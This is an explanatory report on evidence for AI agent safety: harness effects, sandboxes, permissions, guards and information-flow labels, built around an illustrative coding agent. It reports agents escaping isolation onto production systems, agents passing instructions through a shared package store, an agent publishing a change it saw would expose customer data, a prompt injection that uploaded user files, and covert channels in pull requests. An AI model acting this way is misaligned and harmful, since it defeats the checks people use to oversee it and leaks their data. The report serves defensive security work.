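# Combining partial evidence about AI agent behaviour: sandboxes, permissions, actor models and behavioural tests

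## What is being claimed about an agent, and what counts as evidence

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool may fetch information, such as the text of an e-mail, or change something outside the conversation, for example by running a command or paying a bill. A control program called the harness sends the model the task and a record of the steps so far, carries out the tool call that the model writes in reply, and adds the result to the record. It repeats this cycle until the model declares the task complete. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules on agents, describes the same cycle and calls agents "general-purpose" if they handle a wide range of tasks on a user's behalf. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) says this closed loop separates an agent from a single question put to a model,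 because the agent uses the result of its last action to revise what it does next.

The loop also makes it hard to vouch for an agent. A person can read a single answer before acting on it, whereas an agent acts between one answer and the next. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that errors can accumulate over the cycles and that some actions are irreversible. Nobody can list in advance every task and document that a general-purpose agent will meet, which adds to the difficulty. Engineers therefore draw on several sources of evidence. They confine the agent, restrict its authority, form a view of what sort of actor it is, and watch it work on sample tasks. Assurance means giving others good reason to rely on a system, and it requires working out what these sources establish together.

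### From the model to the deployment

Asking whether a model is safe is underspecified for an agent, because the same model can behave very differently depending on what surrounds it. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) assesses the deployment, which has six parts: the language model with its settings, the prompt, the policy and procedure documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment. The environment includes the users and the mix of tasks they bring. A run is one completed pass through a task, and a claim containing "always" or "never" concerns every run the deployment could produce. A claim about a rate needs a statement of how often each type of task comes up, since an agent that fails only on difficult tasks may fail rarely or constantly, depending on the mix. Changing any of the six parts creates a new deployment, because it may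 change the runs.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), divides the system differently, into model, harness and environment. The harness isn't a separate item in Huang's list. Its built-in instructions belong with the prompt, its functions with the tools and its approval settings with the permissions. An assessor should also record anything about the harness that the list doesn't cover, such as how the harness shortens a long history, because differences between harnesses matter a good deal in practice.

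The clearest measurements come from *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models in five harnesses on 212 software tasks, each containing a trap. Every task had a harmless twin, to distinguish agents that avoided harm from agents that could not do the work. A task counted as harmful if the agent caused verified harm in any of four runs, and it entered the score only if the agent had passed the twin all four times. GLM-5.3 passed 96.2% of the twins in both Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and OpenAI's Codex, but it caused harm on 28.4% of the eligible tasks in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex. GLM-5.3 is the extreme case; the harm rate for Moonshot's Kimi-K3 stayed between 36.5% and 43.6% across all five harnesses.

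Run records suggest one way a harness can have such an effect. Codex, unlike Mini-SWE-agent, instructs the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 was asked to let anyone download a company's internal support files without logging in. In its written reasoning, it noted that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but then cited the harness's rules on approval and autonomy as grounds for going ahead, and published the change. In another Codex run, Kimi-K3 took the instruction to keep going to be about finishing tasks, and stopped. So behaviour varies between runs even when the deployment is completely specified.

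*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence with other harnesses and a different set of 128 cases, in which a document the agent handles contains a hostile instruction. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded in 54.7% of runs in the harness OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot, while the agent completed more than 90% of the legitimate tasks in all three. The ranking of models also changed with the harness. MiniMax M3 resisted attacks better than GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw and Hermes, but worse in Nanobot. A language model scored these runs, so the individual figures are less reliable than those of Feng and colleagues, who checked files, logs and databases by program. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adding executable tools changed models' safety even with prompts and policies held fixed, though it tested this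 only in one simulated setting of financial transactions.

The same output from an agent can call for different evidence depending on whether a person reviews it before it is used. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) imagine a small piece of code that repairs a failing test. If a developer reads the code before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and whether it fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same code unreviewed, the main concerns are the consequences of an unnoticed mistake and the agent's consistency, because the same agent will make the next such decision alone.

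### A coding agent and three losses

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate the argument. A company runs a coding agent on one repository, the shared store of a product's source code. The agent reads bug reports, which strangers can file, and tries to reproduce each bug by running code in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). It then writes a fix and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared code. A human reviewer accepts or rejects it. The agent handles 10,000 such tasks a year.

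| Part of the deployment | In the coding agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Model | One fixed version of a commercial language model, with fixed settings |
| Prompt | Standing instructions from the team that runs the agent |
| Policies | The project's coding rules and its procedure for security bugs |
| Tools | A command line in the virtual machine, a file editor, code search, a function that opens pull requests |
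| Permissions | Read the repository, write to the agent's own branches (separate working copies), open pull requests; no right to merge them into the main code |
| Environment | The virtual machine and its network, the repository, the strangers who file reports, the reviewers, 10,000 tasks a year |

Three losses would matter to this company. Secret data could leak. The virtual machine needs a password for a private software store to build the product, and the repository's records include unpublished vulnerabilities. A change could also reach production, the version that customers use, without anyone's approval. Or the agent could propose a harmful change and a reviewer could approve it, even though every barrier and permission works as the company intended. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) uses a similar agent as an example and stresses how much depends on the reviewer,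 who must judge whether the repair affects security elsewhere and whether the tests that the agent wrote for its own code are meaningful.

A claim is a statement about a named deployment that evidence is meant to support. The three losses call for different claims. The company can reasonably aim for losses involving secrets or unapproved changes never to happen. For harmful changes that pass review, it can only aim for a low rate, because no program can recognise every harmful change. How low the rate needs to be depends on the number of tasks. At 10,000 tasks a year, a loss that occurs in one task in 10,000 happens once a year on average.

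Writing the description is a task in itself. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a comparable decision for a fictional robotics firm that wants an agent to write product code. Their method calls for an account of the system in its context as well as an argument that it is safe. In their trial, trying to make both understandable led them to revise the system as well as the argument.

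### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about such an agent is partial in Dykstra's sense. "Imperfect" understanding suggests a flawed grasp of the whole, whereas "partial" understanding may be accurate and well supported for some components, behaviours and periods but absent for others. A passing test is evidence about the behaviour it exercises, a proof holds within its model and assumptions, and a log is evidence of the events it records. Even without errors, each can mislead if someone applies it outside its scope, which is why Dykstra's conditions for holding people to account begin with stating the scope. Evidence can also be flawed, but fixing a faulty test does not widen its scope.

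A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent can reach. It is a structural constraint, meaning that software or hardware outside the model enforces the limits, so they hold whatever the model outputs, as long as the enforcement works. In the example, the virtual machine could refuse all network connections except those to the repository and the software store. Enforcement can fail. In July 2026, according to Feng and colleagues, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations crossed isolation boundaries and ran unauthorised code on the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An environment can also be called a sandbox without being isolated. In one of Feng and colleagues' own test runs, an agent distrusted a program and tried it on copied files in a folder that the agent called a sandbox. The program still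 wrote ten junk files to the real workspace, because copying the inputs did not limit where it could write. Even a working sandbox gives no assurance about the quality of what the coding agent proposes in the repository, which the agent must be able to reach to do its job.

A permission authorises an agent to perform a given action on a given resource. The coding agent may open a pull request but not merge one. A guard, a program outside the model that checks each proposed action and refuses those that break a rule, can enforce finer distinctions. Huang shows that such a guard gives an exact guarantee, provided that every relevant call passes through it and the state it checks is still current when the call runs. But a guard can only refuse actions, so it can block a merge that lacks approval but can't make the agent run a diagnostic after a repair. Dykstra also notes that an action can be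 within a system's permissions and still go against what the organisation wanted.

An actor model is a hypothesis about an agent's abilities, aims and dispositions, used to predict what it will do in untested situations. For example, one might suppose that the coding agent tries to fix whatever a report describes, has no aim of its own to leak secrets, and is poor at noticing instructions that a stranger has hidden in a report. From this, one can predict how it would respond to a kind of attack that nobody has tried. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far behaviour can support such a hypothesis. It shows that even if an agent chooses what it expects to work best, and has learned correctly what its decisions bring about in a familiar environment, its past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new one. In the paper's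 example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and the patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The system could hold either of two sets of beliefs about the disease that fit all the earlier data equally well but lead to opposite choices for the new patients.

A behavioural test is a recorded run of the agent on a chosen task, judged against a stated requirement. Of the four kinds of evidence, only tests show the model, tools, prompt and surroundings working together, and they regularly reveal failures that nobody predicted. Testing can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none, an old limit in software engineering that *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) restates for neural networks. The test conditions also limit what a result shows. Feng and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex with their approval checks switched off, and they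 warn against reading the figures as the products' performance under stricter settings. They also raise the issue of evaluation awareness, an agent's recognition that it is being tested. The agent may neglect safety to finish the task if it thinks the test measures performance, or become unusually cautious if it thinks the test measures safety, so results can understate or overstate how safely it normally behaves.

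Each kind of evidence supports a claim with a different qualification. A sandbox or a permission supports a claim about all runs, provided the enforcement works. A test supports a claim about the runs observed. An actor model supports a claim that holds if the agent is of the kind the model describes. More evidence of one kind does not establish the claims that need another. Ten thousand clean tests do not establish a claim about all runs, and a flawless sandbox is no evidence that the agent writes good code. If the company replaces the model, its test results describe a deployment that no longer exists, but the reasoning behind the sandbox still applies because it included no assumptions about the model. A more capable model may still find a weakness that the old one missed, which makes it less certain that the enforcement will work. Treating last month's clean tests as reassurance about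 next year requires a further assumption, either that next year's tasks will resemble the tested ones or that the agent is of a kind whose conduct carries over. The second assumption is an actor model, though often an unwritten one.

### Three ways in which evidence combines

Some claims are true only if several conditions all hold. For example, the claim that no change reaches production without approval requires that the agent's account cannot merge, that the repository's approval rule is switched on, and that no automatic release job picks up code from the agent's own branches. If any one of these conditions fails, the claim fails, however secure the others are. If assessors can show that each condition has at most a 1% chance of failing over the year (an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one fails is at most 3%, the sum of the three limits. This holds whether or not the failures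 are related, and each further condition raises the limit. Huang adds risk limits in the same way to combine several requirements on one deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to the structured arguments developers use to justify a claim of safety, calls the corresponding pattern a layered argument, in which each layer, such as data checks, model robustness or human oversight, has to meet its own criteria.

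With alternative safeguards, harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose an automatic scanner and a human reviewer both examine each pull request, and each misses one harmful change in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one harmful change in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same changes, one in ten does and the second check adds nothing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* calls an argument from such safeguards a barrier argument and defines it by "multiple independent safeguards". This definition assumes independence, which an assessor has to check. Two safeguards are dependent if something makes them more likely to fail together, which can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a fluent description of the change, written by the agent, may lead the reviewer to overlook a problem that the scanner also missed.

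Several lines of evidence can also bear on the same claim without any of them preventing harm. The company may have 500 clean test runs and an expert's study of last year's pull requests, both suggesting that the agent seldom proposes harmful changes. Together they can justify more confidence than either alone, to the extent that they could go wrong independently. If the testers and the expert worked from one engineer's list of what counts as harmful, an omission from that list misleads both. Huang's rule is to count two sources as one if they share labels, the verdicts that mark a run as good or bad. Multiplying the two sources' chances of error, as if they were locks on a door, would be a mistake because even a correct study does not stop a harmful change.

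People who disagree about whether an agent is safe enough often disagree about which of these three patterns applies, and the answer can depend on details of how the safeguards are set up. Suppose the company protects its secrets with the virtual machine's network limits and a program that scans outgoing traffic for passwords. If the scanner runs on separate hardware, it is an alternative safeguard, and the agent has to get past both to leak a secret. If it runs inside the virtual machine, that machine's integrity is a necessary link for both protections, and an agent that gained control of the machine could defeat them together. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but the probability of a leak may differ by orders of magnitude.

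## Sandboxes and what isolation establishes

A model affects files or servers only when a program acts on its output. Brooker (2026) bases his approach to agent safety on this point in *Agent Safety is a Box*. A sandbox puts a check between that program and the resource it tries to use. Sandboxing is older than language models. Krzyzanowski (2020), in *Application Sandboxing*, recommends it for running games from unknown developers and for studying suspected malware.

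### From a request to a refusal

Suppose the coding agent, while reproducing a bug, writes a command to read a file outside its working folder. The harness starts a program to run the command. That program cannot read the disk by itself, because the processor reserves direct access to hardware for the kernel, the core of the operating system. It has to request the file from the kernel through a system call. The kernel checks the request against the rules attached to the program and returns either the contents or an error. The agent may try other commands, but the kernel applies the same check to every attempt to open the file.

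The harness could also inspect the command before running it, but this is weaker. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a command can start further programs whose actions the harness doesn't inspect. Restrictions in the operating system cover every program in the sandbox, however it started. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agent security, distrusts lists of "safe" commands for a similar reason. After researchers showed that one company's agent would run an attacker's code through a command on such a list, he wrote that he prefers to assume a command can do anything its process is allowed to do, and to limit the process.

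### What each mechanism blocks and what it has to trust

Engineers usually build a sandbox from one or more of four mechanisms. Process restrictions limit what a program can do on an ordinary machine. A container gives the program its own view of the file system and of other running programs, but still uses the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine runs the agent's code on a separate kernel, which a program called the hypervisor isolates from the host. Network limits control which outside addresses the code can contact.

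| Mechanism | What it blocks | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Access to files, system calls and connections that the rules exclude | The host's kernel and the rules |
| Container | Access to the host's other files and programs | The host's kernel, and the software that sets up the container |
| Virtual machine | Direct contact with the host's kernel | The hypervisor, the simulated devices, the processor, and the settings for any folders shared with the host |
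| Network limits | Connections to addresses that are not on a list | The filter, whatever forces all traffic through it, and every service on the list |

The right-hand column describes the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the constraint to hold. For a container, this includes the host's kernel. The kernel is usually Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of source code, although any one machine uses only part of it. A virtual machine gives the agent's code a narrower interface to the host, but its simulated devices add code that must also work correctly.

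Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three of these arrangements in use. Code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service runs in a container with an additional protective layer called gVisor. The coding tool Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine under process restrictions that, by default, let it write only in the working folder and block network access. At launch, the office assistant Claude Cowork ran inside a full virtual machine. Of the six main isolation mechanisms around that machine, only two operate outside its kernel. An assessor can count only those two against an agent that gains full control inside the machine, because the other four would not survive such an agent.

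Isolation can also reduce the evidence available from other sources. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

The word "sandbox" covers all of this and some much weaker arrangements. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommends a published scale that grades enforcement from 0 to 4. At 1, the program inside can ignore the restriction, as it can with a network setting it is merely expected to follow. At 2, the program cannot bypass the restriction but an operator could change it. At 3, the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 is for structural limits. Such a scale helps identify sandboxes that depend on the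 agent's cooperation, but it doesn't measure how likely a sandbox is to fail.

### The conditions for a guarantee

The conditions under which such a check amounts to a guarantee date from the early 1970s. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, proposed what engineers now call a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data or to other programs. It has to meet three conditions:

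- Every access goes through it.
- The programs under its control cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the first condition complete mediation. They also recommended refusing whatever the rules do not expressly allow. An omission from the rules then blocks legitimate work, which someone will notice, instead of opening an unnoticed gap.

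Agents make all three conditions harder to meet. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that violated the first condition. The tool read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the project, so hostile settings could run code before that check. The second condition is hard to meet when the agent's working folder contains files that configure the agent. NVIDIA wants the operating system to block the agent from changing any such file, even with the user's approval, because these files can define commands that run outside the sandbox.

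A component's small size makes thorough checking possible but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor and other long-established components of its sandboxes have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network filter it had written itself. Unlike the new filter, the older components had been through years of attacks by well-resourced adversaries.

If the conditions hold, no sequence of outputs the model could produce leads to a forbidden access. This result assumes that the trusted computing base works, the configuration is the one the assessor examined, and the reachable services do only what the assessor assumed. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state a theorem of this type for a guard, close to Huang's: if the guard contains no language model, applies its rules correctly and sees every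 action, nothing the model writes can cause an action the rules deny. The theorem follows almost immediately from its premises, so the hard part is showing that a real system satisfies them.

The result covers even a model that is trying to get out, and it gives a simple limit on risk:

P(forbidden access) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails)

The agent's abilities can affect the right-hand side of this formula even though they don't appear in it, because a more capable agent is more likely to find a flaw in the hypervisor. The guarantee is independent of the model only if the trusted computing base has no exploitable flaw. Otherwise the assessor has to judge how well this agent could search for one.

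### Why information is harder to confine than actions

Preventing a program from passing on what it knows is much harder than blocking a named action, such as opening a particular file, which requires a check at one place. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program will not pass the data to the program's owner. The program might write the data to a file the owner can read, or hide it in an output it legitimately has to produce, such as the bill for its services. It might also use a covert channel, which is any effect not intended for communication that an outsider can observe, such as the load the program places on the machine.

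The coding agent's equivalent of the bill is the pull request. Suppose, for illustration, that the wording and layout of each pull request give the agent ten yes-or-no choices that no reviewer would find odd. Thirteen pull requests could then carry a 128-bit secret to a reader who knew how to interpret the choices, and the agent handles 10,000 tasks a year. Filtering network addresses would not prevent this, because the pull requests go where they should. Reviewers could narrow the channel by imposing a fixed format, but an agent that writes code will always have some freedom in how to write it. Keeping the secret out of the sandbox is more reliable because, as Anthropic points out, credentials that never enter it cannot be leaked from it by a user, an attacker or the model.

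Lampson also held that if a confined program calls a program the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. For agents, this means that every service they can reach belongs inside the boundary being assessed. Anthropic learned this from an outside researcher's report about Cowork. The network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work, but those servers also accept file uploads. Hidden instructions in a document led Claude to upload the user's files to an attacker's account, and the filter allowed it because the destination was permitted. Anthropic now assumes that allowing a service allows everything the service can do, and its filter passes only requests that carry the credentials issued to the virtual machine they come from.

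The same reasoning applies to programs that act on the agent's output. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a 2026 commentary by a security researcher, mentions seven case studies of sandbox escapes in popular coding tools, all involving trusted software outside the sandbox that interacted with the restricted agent. It concludes that the boundary must include every system that receives, trusts or acts on the agent's output. For the coding agent, that would include any automatic build job that runs code from the agent's branches on another machine. If that machine has wider network access than the virtual machine, the agent's code gets that wider access when it runs there.

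### What proof and attack testing add

One of the two main ways an assessor can check the boundary itself is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification. The best-known example for isolation is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel reduced to a few basic functions. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code follow an abstract specification. A computer checked every step. For all inputs, the proof rules out whole classes of error in that code, including the memory errors behind many break-ins. The work took about 20 person-years.

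The proof assumed that the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions), about 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware were correct. Murray, Matichuk, Brassil and colleagues (2013) later proved that seL4, when suitably configured, also prevents information from flowing between partitions unless the policy allows it. This comes close to what Lampson's customer wanted, but the proof does not cover timing channels, in which one program infers something from how long operations take. The hardware assumption is also substantial. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory even if the kernel's code was correct.

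A verified kernel would remove a large item from the coding agent's trusted computing base. The proof would not cover whether the list of permitted addresses is sensible or whether the software store refuses uploads.

Attack testing works on the system as installed, with its actual settings and add-ons, so it can uncover a false assumption in a proof. The commentary in SC Media recommends observing what happens when the agent's task is blocked, when a tool fails, and when untrusted content tries to redirect it, and confirming that the controls stop the attempted violations. As with other tests, a clean result proves little by itself, because it shows only that this attacker did not get through in the time available.

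A failed attack is better evidence of isolation when the attacker is more capable. Willison reported that GPT-5.5 had so far failed to break out of a sandbox he had built for running Python code, and he described the sandbox as promising. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays a successful attack from the blog of the security firm Trail of Bits. Its writer had suspected that GPT 5.6-Cyber would defeat a virtual machine, and "the frequency and manner of its success removed all doubt." The two results concern different sandboxes, so they don't measure progress between models. Still, a record of failed attacks should state which model made them, because the record loses value when a stronger model appears. The Trail of Bits writer adds that even harmless-looking features, such as a display, give an attacker more to work with. A coding agent's virtual machine doesn't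 need a display, so it can be removed without affecting the agent's work.

Outsiders can test a boundary only if they know something about it. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, said in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that it is understandable for a developer not to publish a detailed description of its sandbox, but that problems are more likely to be found if more people look for them. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that security should not depend on keeping the design secret.

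### The coding agent's secrets

The first of the company's three losses was a leak of the software store's password or of unpublished vulnerabilities, and these two secrets need different treatment. The agent needs packages from the store but not the password, so a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) can run outside the virtual machine and add the password to approved requests. Willison describes a commercial sandbox where the code inside has only a meaningless placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real secret only on requests to a named host. The model then has no password to reveal, even if a hostile bug report manipulates it. The agent can still use the access that the password gives. If the store accepts uploads, the agent could copy confidential material there, so the proxy should allow only downloads.

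The vulnerability records are harder to protect, because an agent that fixes security bugs has to read about them. If outsiders can read its pull requests, information can leave through them even under strict network limits. The company could give the agent a copy of the repository without these records for ordinary bugs, and handle security bugs in a second deployment whose pull requests only staff can see. It could then claim that no run of the first deployment discloses the password or the records, provided that the hypervisor, the host, the proxy and the copying procedure all work and that the store and the repository behave only as described. The second deployment would support a weaker claim, because its agent knows the secrets and people read its output.

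The company is unlikely to have a formal proof for a commercial hypervisor. It can instead put a fake secret in the virtual machine, hire skilled testers, and give them and a strong model a week to extract it. This mainly tests whether the trusted computing base is sound. The company can also run a short automatic check after every configuration change, which tries a forbidden connection and confirms that it fails. This check mainly shows whether the configuration is still the one the assessor examined.

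### Can isolation be enough for a very capable agent?

One argument for relying on deterministic boundaries (fixed rules that give the same answer every time) is that the alternatives are weak. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark of hidden hostile instructions succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repetitions. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so the model's defences had nothing to detect, and Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the attack. Brooker argues more generally that people want agents because they solve problems flexibly, and that it is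 hard to guarantee anything about such a system by constraining how it thinks.

Bhattarai and Vu go further and argue that training alone can never guarantee that a model separates its instructions from hostile text. Both reach the model in one stream, so anything that marks a trusted instruction is text that an attacker can imitate. Their proof is only a sketch. It shows that some successful imitation exists, which is enough to rule out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that attacks are common. They also say that a boundary doesn't prevent harm done through permitted actions.

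The main difficulty for this position is that the software enforcing a deterministic rule may have flaws. The Trail of Bits writer says an off-the-shelf virtual machine has "simply too much attack surface" for an agent skilled in hacking. Defenders of isolation can answer that this is an argument for smaller and better boundaries. Mickens says his group published work in 2025 on new software and hardware that would make escapes harder. Coder's chief executive says in the TechRadar piece that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the course of the July 2026 incident. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but independent specialists have said much the same. Willison quotes the security engineer Thomas Ptacek, who believes an openly available model from 2025 could have managed that kind of escape.

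If Ptacek is right, the July failure tells us little about whether a strong sandbox can hold a very capable agent, because both sides would expect a weak one to fail. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology, takes a middle position. It reports that AI safety researchers mostly saw the 2026 incidents as failures of alignment (the effort to give models acceptable aims), while security practitioners saw neglect of basic precautions. Like the practitioners, the essay argues that known measures would have prevented the July attack. But it also argues that securing agents is not a solved problem, and that the methods can be expected to keep pace with more capable agents only if developers invest enough in them.

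In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) draws attention to the channels between sandboxes. In the OpenAI case, the agents' only permitted way out was a proxy that fetched software packages. They found previously unknown flaws in the proxy and also used it to communicate. Green notes that agents in separately isolated sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package store, and that these changed what the recipients did (quoted in Willison). He argues that if the store were replaced with e-mail, chat or shared documents, and the training runs with people's personal agents, all the ingredients of a worm (a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next) would be present. Making each sandbox stronger would not remove this danger, because the instructions travel as ordinary content through a service that the agents are supposed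 to use.

A defender of deterministic boundaries can reply that the boundary was drawn in the wrong place. By Lampson's rule, the shared store belonged inside it, and separate read-only stores would have closed the channel. For content that has to circulate, Bhattarai and Vu propose labels that the model cannot change, so that a program outside the model can block text from an untrusted source from reaching places where it could do damage. This reply works well for the coding agent, which needs one store and one repository, but less well for a personal assistant that has to read and answer strangers' messages. A label can stop the assistant from forwarding a stranger's text to a protected system, but if the rules also forbid any reply that the text has influenced, the assistant can no longer answer those messages.

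## Permission design and the limits of authorised action

A sandbox does not determine how an agent uses the access it needs. The coding agent, for example, has to be able to read strangers' bug reports and to open pull requests. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for coding agents and distinguishes confinement from authorisation. Confinement means that the agent can affect the outside world only through the guard, and authorisation is the choice of what to let through. The paper claims guarantees for confinement even against a hostile agent, but it offers only measurements for authorisation, partly because users can rarely specify in advance everything they intend.

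### Least privilege, access lists and capabilities

The usual starting point for authorisation is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the authority its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among their design principles in 1975. It is harder to apply to an agent than to a program that does one thing, because an agent's needs change with each task, and a standing permission that covers every task allows more than most of them need. In an example from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), an agent needs to send e-mail if the user asks it to write to Alice, but the same permission becomes a way to leak data if the user only wants a summary of unread messages.

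The two classic ways to record authority are access lists and capabilities. An access list is attached to a resource and specifies who may do what with it. For example, the repository's list might let the agent's account write to any branch the agent has created. A capability is an unforgeable reference, held by a program, that both identifies a resource and carries the authority to use it. A program can act on the resource only if someone has given it the reference. The company could give the coding agent a capability for one new branch at the start of each task and cancel it at the end. An error in today's task could then not damage last month's branches, which the access list would still leave open. If the capability is a secret string, the model should see only a placeholder for it, as with the software store's password.

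Some capability systems descend from Carl Hewitt's "actor model" of concurrent computing, in which independent processes communicate by sending messages. Hewitt's model is unrelated to an actor model in the sense of a hypothesis about an agent.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. That directory also contained the billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

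The compiler was a deputy for both the operators and the customer, and it used the operators' authority to carry out the customer's request. Capabilities prevent this particular mistake. The customer gives the compiler a reference to the output file instead of its name, and can do so only for files the customer may write to. The compiler uses that reference to write debugging output and its own to write statistics.

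Hempel and colleagues apply Hardy's term, "confused deputy", to an agent that follows an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. The coding agent works for the company but reads text from strangers. An attacker can use a bug report to ask it to do something the company allows, for a purpose the company would reject. Hardy's remedy helps less here. The compiler's code fixed which reference went with which write, whereas an agent chooses by running a model over text that mixes the team's instructions with the stranger's report. If the agent holds one reference to private records and another to a public pull request, the report may lead it to copy the records into the pull request. Designers have responded by narrowing what the agent may do in each task, or by tracking which text could have influenced each action.

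### Narrowing the rules for each task

Progent takes the narrowing approach. Each of its rules names a tool and sets conditions on the arguments, and a guard refuses any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice sent by e-mail. At first the agent may only search for that message. In the list, Alice asks for a summary of recent e-mails to be posted on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes adding permission to read mail and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a further change restricts posts to that name. One of the e-mails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

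The model that proposes changes can fall for this instruction too, so Progent does not rely on it. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the calls that the old and new rules allow:

allowed calls(new rules) ⊆ allowed calls(old rules)

A change to the agent's permissions takes effect automatically unless it would add to the calls the agent can make, in which case someone has to approve it. Hostile text therefore cannot enlarge the agent's authority unless an approver agrees.

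Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data. With GPT-4o, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, they automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

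The guarantee is only as good as the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make errors when they write policies by hand, and that Progent does not address attacks on the agent's text output, such as a misleading summary. A rule about a single call also doesn't track where the content came from. For example, rules that let the coding agent read vulnerability records and open pull requests don't stop it from copying a record into a pull request.

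### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control addresses this gap by attaching labels to data and passing them on to anything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES on this principle. Each label has one part for secrecy and one for trustworthiness. A result derived from several inputs is secret if any input is secret, and untrusted if any input is untrusted. Nobody can yet tell precisely which inputs shaped a model's output, so by default the output gets the combined label of everything in the model's context (the text available to it). The table shows the coding agent working through an illustrative task.

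| Step | Label of the data read | Label of the agent's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the team's instructions | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| Reads a stranger's bug report | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| Reads an unpublished vulnerability record | Trusted, secret | Untrusted, secret |
| Tries to open a pull request that outsiders can read | None | The guard refuses, because the content is labelled secret |

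The refusal in the last row results from a secrecy policy, which lets data go only to people allowed to read it. FIDES also has a trust policy, which permits consequential actions only if no untrusted data has influenced them. The trust policy would stop the coding agent from opening any pull request, since every task starts with a stranger's report. The company could use the trust policy for a few actions, such as changing the build settings, and only the secrecy policy for pull requests. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the secrecy policy limits what a hijacker can achieve but doesn't prevent the hijacking. A hostile report could still lead the coding agent to propose a bad fix that contains no secrets.

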